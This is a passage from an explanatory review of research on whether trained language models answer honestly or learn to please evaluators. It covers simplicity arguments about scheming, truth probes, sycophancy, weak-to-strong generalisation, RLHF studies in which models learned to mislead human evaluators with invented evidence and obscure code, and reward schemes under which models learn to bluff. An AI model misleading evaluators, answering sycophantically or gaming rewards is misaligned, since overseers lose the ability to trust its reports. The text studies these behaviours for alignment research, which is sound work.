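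Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why training favours simple solutions. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that simple solutions leave more parameters free for other purposes. On that view, 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matter, and neither would 9,000. But if each extra bit halves a solution's initial probability, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. The evidence that probability falls this steeply comes from tiny networks, such as those Mingard and colleagues studied. So even with a complete count of bits, we couldn't predict the result without also measuring how strongly training penalises each bit in a large model.

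### Counting the possible solutions

We can also compare two kinds of solution by counting how many there are of each. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from it will probably be an X. There are many ways to be wrong about hard questions and only one way to be right about all of them, so this argument seems to imply that honest models are very unlikely.

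In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) parody Carlsmith's use of such arguments. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and more than 10^430,000,000 functions fit all 992 examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. By counting alone, the network should almost never learn to add, but networks trained on this task do solve new problems.

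Training can also find solutions that fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out data. The network fitted the training examples almost perfectly but got less than 53% of the test examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. Gradient descent doesn't normally end up at such bad solutions, even though some have parameters close to those of successful networks.

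The parody convincingly answers anyone who counts functions and treats them all as equally likely, but it doesn't refute an argument that counts parameter settings. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no parameters determine what a network does. A rule that fixes 10 of them leaves the other 10 free, so 1,024 settings produce it. A rule that fixes 12 leaves 8 free, so 256 settings produce it. The simpler rule, which fixes fewer parameters, is four times as common. One participant in the debate noted that counting and simplicity are then much the same thing. Counting settings also explains why the network learns to add, if a large share of the settings produce addition.

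Belrose and Pope also object to simplicity arguments. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely solutions short descriptions, calling a solution simple only repeats that it is likely. Carlsmith makes nearly the same point and calls this "trivial simplicity". They are right that intuitions about simplicity can't replace evidence about what networks learn. The objection applies equally to the argument that honesty is the natural rule and to the argument that predicting the evaluator takes only a short pointer.

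Networks ordinarily generalise well, but this is weak evidence that they learn to answer honestly. An evaluation simulator also generalises well, since it answers new questions correctly whenever the evaluator would. The held-out examples in the addition experiment had true labels, but a network that had only learned to predict a competent person's sums would have done just as well on them.

One of the biases that Belrose and Pope cite against scheming might even favour the simulator. Networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. Changing a single character can turn a correct program into a faulty one. If the engineer wouldn't notice the change, her verdict stays the same while the true answer flips. Her opinion of hard code may therefore be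 the lower-frequency function, and simpler in that sense. This is only suggestive, because a pretrained model doesn't work directly with raw characters, and its internal representations of two programs that differ by one character may be very different.

### A simulator that thinks for itself

In the online discussion of the 2021 report, one writer argued that the name "human simulator" misdescribes the problem by suggesting a model whose goal is to please people. On this reading, the simulator's goal may be to answer correctly, and its fault is that it infers the answer from the footage and does not use what the predictor has computed.

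Without a predictor, a network trained on correct answers to questions that people can answer would learn some way of working out those answers. There would be no obvious reason for it to also predict what a person would think. But its training wouldn't teach it to answer questions that are too hard for people, so it would fail on those for lack of ability.

The predictor learns from camera footage, which nobody has to label, so human judgement doesn't limit what it can learn. A direct translator can use this knowledge. But if translation is too complicated, it may be simpler for the reporter to answer the training questions by its own reasoning. Such a reporter might reason much as people do, or it might use quite different concepts that happen to work on the same questions. Either way, it would probably not generalize far beyond the questions it was trained on.

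This reading fits the count in which the reporter doesn't reuse the predictor's model of people. It fits the other count less well, because there the simulator uses the whole world model to predict what the evaluator will say, and it may accurately predict her answers to very hard questions. The two kinds of simulator should also make different mistakes. A code checker that does its own reasoning might catch some faults that the engineer overlooks, whereas one that predicts her verdicts would pass them.

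A language model uses the same parameters to predict text and to answer questions, so it doesn't have a separate predictor and reporter. Training it on a few thousand labelled answers probably leads it to make more use of abilities it already has, rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

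## What pretrained language models learn from limited or faulty supervision

How readily a language model learns to answer honestly depends on what it learned in pretraining. Researchers have looked inside models for a representation of truth, and have trained models on faulty labels to test whether their answers are better than the labels.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations at one layer. To build one for truth, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran statements with known answers through a model and recorded the activations h at the last token of each. They subtracted the average activations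 μ and fitted a list of weights w to the formula

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If there were only two activations, with h − μ = (1, 0.5) and w = (2, −1), the sum would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the probe would give the statement an 82% chance of being true. The main model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Fitting the probe changes only w, which researchers call a truth direction, and leaves the model unchanged.

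A probe can learn a shortcut, as a network can, so a high score on the kind of statement it was trained on is weak evidence that it detects truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, these probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, which means that they ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time. A probe that only detected whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence, so they seem to detect something closer to truth.

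Truth probes can also transfer across much larger differences in subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, mainly on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. This suggests that the model has a general representation of truth, since "A triangle has three sides" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" have little in common besides being true.

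### Sycophantic answers

The same probes failed almost completely on two other sets of examples, with an AUC of about 0.55. One set consisted of sycophantic answers, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again on behalf of an invented user who claimed relevant expertise and said which answer he believed. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, and compared these cases with ones in which the model had kept its original answer.

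In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so Ying and colleagues labeled the true ones as lies and called the set "expectation-inverted". Because these labels reverse the truth, a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0. The scores suggest that the probes tracked neither the truth nor the user's expectation.

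The failure on sycophantic answers matters most for the code checker, because a sycophantic model replaces its own answer with a person's judgement, as an evaluation simulator does. But some of these answers may not be lies. If somebody with a doctorate in mathematics says the answer is A, that is some evidence for A, and a model could honestly change its estimate. A probe trained on the sycophantic set itself detected the switched answers with an AUC above 0.95. This shows that the activations differ when the model switches, but not that the model still represents its first answer as true.

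Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the sets together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that a model contains truth directions of varying generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single kind of statement, and that training on one kind often misses the general ones. This counters the claim that no general direction exists, but it helps less with finding that direction, because the joint probe's training set included labelled sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues could identify those by asking each question again without the user's opinion. The developers of a code checker can't do that if the model absorbed the engineer's opinions in training, because the prompt contains no opinion to remove. The joint probe also doesn't strictly detect truth, since it learned to classify true statements as lies when the prompt asked for dishonesty.

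Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, seems to make the problem worse. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the other kinds of statement detected sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Post-training usually rewards answers that people approve of, but the comparison doesn't show whether this or another part of post-training caused the drop.

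A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the smaller model's internal signals while it answered factual questions. Most of the specialised directions made correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones, but the general direction made them less likely. The effects were small, but they are a reason not to assume that a model uses whatever a probe finds to produce its answers.

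### Harder questions

A code checker would have to generalize from easy code to hard code, and Poulis and colleagues tested a simple version of this step. In one task, a probe judged whether sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" were true. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer, but the probe trained on the easier task did not learn to use it. The shorter lists require no real counting, because a sentence about two cities can be judged from two separate facts.

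Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on equations with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on equations with three. But on the hardest equations, even a probe trained on them could do badly. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' own answers, so the models may have been unable to solve them. All the models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the probes used only the last token. A larger model might represent the answers more clearly, or in a form that a linear probe at one token can't detect.

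The wording of the prompt also mattered. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city produced truth directions almost at right angles to those found without the question. With such an instruction, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations worked well on simple factual statements, with an average AUC of 0.96.

### Models with a wrong answer for Bob

Unlike these two studies, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) deliberately trained models to give wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models of up to 12 billion parameters, training each one further on a small amount of data for each of 12 tasks, which produced 96 "quirky" models. If the name Alice appeared in the prompt, the training labels were correct. If the name was Bob, the labels followed a systematically wrong rule. In the addition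 task, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model learned to reject 12 + 25 = 37 for Bob and accept 12 + 25 = 47.

The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt. A probe could fit this data equally well by learning to predict the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name in the prompt, where these two rules give different answers.

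The best kind of probe trained on easy questions had an average AUC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The probes trained on easy questions recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores. The activations on Bob's prompts still contained the correct answers, since a probe trained on correct labels there did almost as well as one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts.

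Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answers instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe got at least 95% of the way from chance to its best score on familiar examples. Choosing the layer this way requires no labels for Bob's prompts, so developers could do it for questions they can't answer.

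Two of the methods needed almost no labels. They look for a direction that separates each statement from its negation. When given only easy questions, these probes rarely switched to following the model's output, but they were less accurate and recovered only about 54% of the difference. With all questions, including hard ones, one method recovered 15% and the other 36%. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUC of up to 0.95. The detector can flag unusual processing in the model, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

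The transfer from easy to hard questions worked much better here than in the counting task. The most likely reason is that the questions were hard in different ways. Mallen and colleagues' hard questions involved larger numbers or less populous cities, but the model could answer them in the same way as the easy ones. In the counting task, going from two cities to five required an additional step. Some subtle faults in programs probably also require an additional step to find, while others don't.

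The quirky models are good evidence that a correct answer can remain readable inside a model that gives a wrong one. But their training required them to give the correct answer whenever the prompt mentioned Alice, so it rewarded them for keeping that answer available. A code checker trained only on the engineer's marks is never rewarded for correctly judging the snippets that the engineer gets wrong, though pretraining may have taught it to recognise their faults.

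### Training on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the case in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this set-up at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it as the teacher. It labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is

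performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling model would score 1.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. Students almost always did better than their teachers, but by very different amounts:

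| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | close to 0 with the weakest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The students did worst on the preference task, the one that most resembles how developers train assistants. The "correct" labels for this task were human judgements, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have matched the ceiling model at predicting what people prefer, which may differ from what is correct.

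Burns and colleagues also tested training on labels that are correct but cover only easy cases, as when developers throw out the difficult code snippets. Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles did well on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Large models trained on easy examples from the language tasks often did well across all levels of difficulty. So training on correctly labeled easy cases sometimes generalizes to hard ones, but not reliably.

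### How often students copy mistakes

A student whose answers all matched its teacher's would recover none of the gap. The students in these experiments copied some of their teachers' mistakes but not all. Their agreement with the teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. For example, if a teacher is right on 60% of questions and the student gives the same answer on 75%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 15% of questions.

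Copying increased during training. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. But Burns and colleagues could identify the peak only by checking the student against correct labels, which developers would not have in practice.

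Larger students reproduced the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This suggests that the task itself is easier for a strong pretrained model to learn than a much smaller model's particular mistakes.

Adding a term to the loss function that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the labels, reduced copying further. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The term contains no information about which answers are correct. It helps when the student's prediction is better than the label, and on some tasks it had little effect or did harm.

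### Why a student can do better than its teacher

Burns and colleagues suggest that the teacher's faulty labels make a concept the student already has more salient, or easier for it to use. They tested this with linear probes on some of the language tasks. A probe fitted to the pretrained model with correct labels was right 72% of the time, while a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels was right 82% of the time. When they fine-tuned the pretrained model on the teacher's labels before fitting a probe with correct ones, the probe was right 78% of the time. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations.

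Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that something similar happens in a simplified setting. The correct reward for an input x is a sum of terms, one for each task:

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x).

Awano and Suzuki study a strong model, a two-layer network, that learns from labels supplied by a weak model specialised in one task. Each task has a direction θ that picks out its relevant feature. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a small space with s dimensions, out of the input's d dimensions, without identifying the direction itself. They show that gradient descent finds the right direction after roughly s^(3/2) examples, however large d is. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that would be on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The network retains the features for other tasks if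 enough of its neurons are devoted to them.

This explains well why a pretrained model could need so few labels, but it explains less about how a student corrects its teacher's mistakes. The proof assumes that the teacher's neurons already point almost exactly in the right direction, and it guarantees only that the student's error falls to a level that depends partly on the teacher's error. It also assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that nearly all of them come from the relevant small space. The experiments use only synthetic data.

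*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* offers an explanation that requires neither pretraining nor a stronger student. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) consider a teacher and a student that are linear models of the same size. Each uses the smallest weights that reproduce its training data. The teacher learns from noisy labels, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs.

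An example with invented numbers shows how the student can become more accurate than the teacher. Suppose the correct weights are (3, 0), but noise has led the teacher to learn (3, 1). If the student is trained only on the input (1, 0), which the teacher labels 3, it learns the smallest weights that fit, (3, 0), which are correct. If it is also trained on the input (0, 1), which the teacher labels 1, it learns the teacher's weights, including the error. But if it is trained only on (0, 1), it learns the weights (0, 1), which are worse than the teacher's.

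In general, a student trained on too few labels misses much of what the teacher got right, while one trained on too many reproduces the teacher's noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate which values of m, the number of labels, are favourable and find that, for some noise levels and kinds of data, these values form two separate ranges. They also analyse a student with more features than its teacher, where the bottleneck that filters out the teacher's error is either labels or features, whichever are scarcer.

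The student in the example could fully learn the teacher's error, and avoids it only because it has not seen enough data. This agrees with the two-part code of Marty and colleagues, in which adding a rule for the exceptions shortens the total code once there are enough of them. It also fits the drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw late in training. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for classification. Its bounds on the student's error imply that the teacher must already be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that developers should avoid training the student for too long on the teacher's labels.

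Both explanations can be true at once. Pretraining can make the correct rule quick to learn, and training can end before the student has learned the teacher's exceptions. But if both are true, the model's honesty depends on stopping training early enough, and more feedback of the same kind could make it less honest.

### Leaving out the labels most likely to be wrong

Developers could also discard faulty labels before training the student. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's activations whether each of its answers was correct. They trained it on a dataset with known answers and applied it to other datasets of the same format. The student learned only from the answers with the highest estimates. In multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, 98% of the selected answers were correct.

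By their measure, students recovered between 93% and 114% of the benefit of training on correct labels in the general knowledge tests, and between 89% and 93% in mathematics. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, who measure progress from the teacher's accuracy, whereas Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure it from the student's accuracy before fine-tuning. The two measures differ greatly for one student, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, whose teacher was right only 43.1% of the time. The last column applies the formula of Burns and colleagues to the same accuracies.

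| What the student was fine-tuned on | Accuracy | Benefit recovered, from the student's starting point | Gap recovered, from the teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Randomly chosen teacher labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Trusted teacher labels | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

A student can thus appear to recover most of the gap without having learned anything from its teacher. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that their largest models could do many of their language tasks about as well from five examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning, so some of the gap that these students recovered may reflect what they could already do. The results are still encouraging for eliciting knowledge from a model, but they provide little evidence about how the model would respond to labels that contradict that knowledge.

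Filtering worked in these experiments, and in nearly all the comparisons it beat the simpler approach of keeping the labels about which the teacher was most confident. It would be harder to use with a human evaluator such as the engineer, because developers can't read her activations and her confidence is a poor guide to her blind spots. The estimates also became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied them to a different task format, such as when they moved from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The filter also tends to keep easy examples. Even if it removed every label that the engineer got wrong, the student could still become an evaluation simulator.

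### Are a weak model's mistakes like a person's?

The optimistic reading of weak-to-strong experiments assumes that a small model's mistakes are a fair substitute for human ones, an assumption Burns and colleagues themselves doubt. Their student models had learned from text written by people, so there was no particular reason for them to have learned how a smaller language model goes wrong. Future models that predict people well could copy a human evaluator's mistakes much more easily than a small model's.

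They tested how much this matters by making the teacher's mistakes easier or harder to predict. In one experiment, both teacher and student were linear probes on the activations of the same model, but the teacher could use only some of the activations. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher exactly, and it did little better than the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because the mistakes no longer had a pattern it could learn.

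A more extreme experiment added a sentence to every prompt that gave the teacher's answer and asked what the student thought, so copying required no knowledge of the teacher. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. The confidence term, which had achieved around 80% on the original tasks, achieved less than 5%.

This is strong evidence that students did better than their teachers partly because the teachers' mistakes were hard to predict. It doesn't show that a student would copy a human evaluator as completely. Reading an answer in the prompt is far easier than working out which faults an engineer would overlook in a long program, and some of the engineer's mistakes may follow no pattern a model could learn. Learning from human evaluators probably falls between the original experiments and this one, and will probably get closer to this one as models get better at predicting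 people. Larger students copied fewer mistakes in 2023, but that trend could reverse for mistakes that larger models predict more accurately.

Pretraining data may also have made the experiments too easy. The students had read many correct answers written by people, often to questions much like those in the tests. A model that knows more than any person would have to answer questions whose answers nobody has written down. To approximate this, Burns and colleagues used image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The teacher was an older network that was right 56.6% of the time. A probe trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and one trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap. A student can evidently improve on its teacher without having seen the answers in pretraining, although the teacher's mistakes were again those of a machine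 rather than a person.

Burns and colleagues propose checking their results by having third-graders supervise the strongest models, so that the mistakes in the supervision would be human ones. But adults have written down the answers to most questions a child could be asked, so the models would still have the advantage of having read them.

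## Experiments in which approval and correctness come apart

The mistaken labels in the weak-to-strong experiments came from machines. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant, relies on people's judgement instead. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, as with the simulated robot's backflip, and training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. An answer's correctness affects its score only to the extent that it affects the predicted judgement.

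A model can therefore raise its score in two ways. If q is the share of its answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and f the share of wrong answers they approve, then

approval rate = q·a + (1 − q)·f.

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 65%. It rises to 77.5% if the model learns to answer 75% of the questions correctly. It rises by the same amount if the model still answers only half of them correctly but learns to make its wrong answers convincing enough that evaluators approve 65% of them.

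### Convincing answers about stories and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured which of these changes RLHF produced in two 7-billion-parameter language models.

One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answers. The other model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

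The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. A task-specific one predicted how people judge an answer together with its argument. A general one predicted which of two chatbot replies people prefer, based on votes from the website Chatbot Arena. For programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The imitation's correlation with evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

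Afterwards, people judged the models' answers to 250 questions from each dataset. For the passages, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, they hired 10 engineering and computer science students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

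| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it isn't distorted by a change in which questions the model could answer.

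Evaluators of the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two possible answers. Their error rate also rose by much more than their approval rate did. Since the model's accuracy hardly changed, they must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepted more wrong ones. Greater trust in the model can't, by itself, explain both changes.

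Wen and colleagues found that the error rate rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% with programs. Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise either, since evaluators used the full three minutes for the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

RLHF changed the models' answers in ways that plausibly explain the evaluators' errors. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often invented irrelevant evidence, or started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but the evidence supported its choice and the argument was consistent. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the program written after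 RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed an evaluator's first test.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Part of the question-answering result probably comes from an unusual training set-up, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They examined the code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as insufficient to determine the right answer. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no way to check whether it was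 right.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. It had apparently stopped choosing between the answers and was learning only how to defend one.

They then switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, gave the full story to both it and the reward model, and had the language model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed around 50%. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

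Wen and colleagues responded that the reward models' flaws were intentional, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This reasonably describes many evaluators, but the paper doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage, and it presents the set-up as standard RLHF. A developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer.

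The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, at least for the question-answering task, but it leaves the human results largely intact. The evaluators had the passages and could have checked them, but were still persuaded by arguments that had scored well with a reward model that lacked the passages. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their 72% doesn't show how often people would approve the remaining wrong answers. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment measures how strong that incentive is in practice.

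The programming result is more robust, though it has similar problems. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But rewarding programs for passing two easy tests is a fair approximation of how a hurried reviewer judges code, and the 18-percentage-point rise in approval of wrong programs is large.

### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

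A reward can also favour an unsupported answer when a program checks the answer. A failed test can confirm that code has a fault, but passing any number of tests cannot confirm that it has none. If training nevertheless rewards a code-checking model for answering "correct", the model can get that reward on any program whose faults the tests miss. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied how large the reward has to be before a model stops looking for faults.

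Most of their experiments used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language, because a program can check them exactly. Suppose A and B are facts, C follows from A and B together, and D follows from C. Then D is derivable, and the chain of steps from A and B to D is the proof. If D instead follows from F, and nothing establishes F, then D is underivable. To prove this, the model has to list everything that follows, namely A, B and C, so a checker can confirm that the list is complete and doesn't include D. The actual puzzles had 20 such statements, and each underivable puzzle differed from a derivable one by a single symbol in one rule.

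The payments were as follows:

| Answer | Payment on a derivable puzzle | Payment on an underivable puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| "Derivable", with a valid proof | 1 | not possible |
| "Derivable", without a valid proof | b | b |
| "Underivable", with a valid list | not possible | r |
| "Underivable", with an invalid list | 0 | 0 |

Answering "derivable" on an underivable puzzle is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the model produces a valid list. If that happens with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so bluffing earns a higher average reward when pr is less than b.

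The training algorithm, GRPO, amplifies this difference. Here it samples eight answers to the same puzzle and reinforces those with a higher reward than the group's average. With b = 0.6, r = 0.621 and p = 0.77, an attempt receives a reward of 0.478 on average. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the expected average is 0.539, so training makes bluffs more likely and attempts less likely. The next group then tends to contain more bluffs.

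Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction with several Datalog models, two code models and a model that could answer "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. They counted a run as collapsed if, by the end of the run, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant test items. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, where p is the success rate before reinforcement learning, but runs with pr/b far below 1 usually did.

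### Getting better before giving up

Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. Checking the lists rewards valid ones, so p tends to rise during training. If it rises far enough while the model still makes attempts, attempts begin to earn more reward than bluffs, and honesty recovers. If the model stops making attempts first, it can no longer learn to make better ones.

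To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. Every "underivable" answer earned r with a fixed probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not its list was valid. At the start, the average payment was the same as with the checker, but better lists no longer earned more. The results for one 3-billion-parameter model, with b = 0.6 and an initial p of 0.77, were:

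| r | pr/b | How the reward worked | Underivable puzzles judged correctly at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.80 | checker | 0% |
| 0.737 | 0.95 | checker | 68% to 85% |
| 0.737 | 0.95 | lottery | 0% to 1% |
| 0.831 | 1.07 | checker | 94% to 96% |
| 0.831 | 1.07 | lottery | 87% |

At a ratio of 0.95, the four runs with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48% and then recovered, while all four lottery runs collapsed. By the end, the success rate in the checked runs had risen to about 0.87, which brought the ratio above 1. The two rewards were equal at the start, so their initial size can't explain the different outcomes.

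Before running an experiment on harder puzzles with a ratio of 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded their prediction that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of staying honest and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs stayed honest by their standard, though they ended at 20% to 47%, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs. These results could have contradicted the prediction but were consistent with it, although three checked runs are too few to confirm such small probabilities.

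A ratio above 1 did not guarantee that honesty rose from the beginning. "Derivable" is the right answer to derivable puzzles, and training the model to say so there also made it say so more often on underivable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the condition for a single training step to increase honesty as

pr/b > 1 + κ,

where p now gives more weight to puzzles on which the model still varies its verdict. The term κ measures the pull from the derivable puzzles, and it shrinks as the model's verdicts on those become consistent. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% and then recovered to between 94% and 98%.

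The effect was much larger in the code models. With a ratio of 1.25, one of them labeled 66% of faulty programs as faulty before reinforcement learning, none after 30 steps and 39% after 100. Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the drop, but the model soon labeled every correct program as faulty. A large reward for finding faults had a similar side effect. At a ratio of 3, the two models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%.

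These experiments show the mechanism clearly, but on a small scale. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, many conditions had only one run, and the researchers deliberately rewarded unsupported answers. The reward is wrong about underivable puzzles in a way that a model can learn, as in the theorem on learnable mistakes. That theorem concerns a model that already behaves optimally, whereas these runs show how rewards and skill affect whether a model learns to do so.

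### What the model still represents after the collapse

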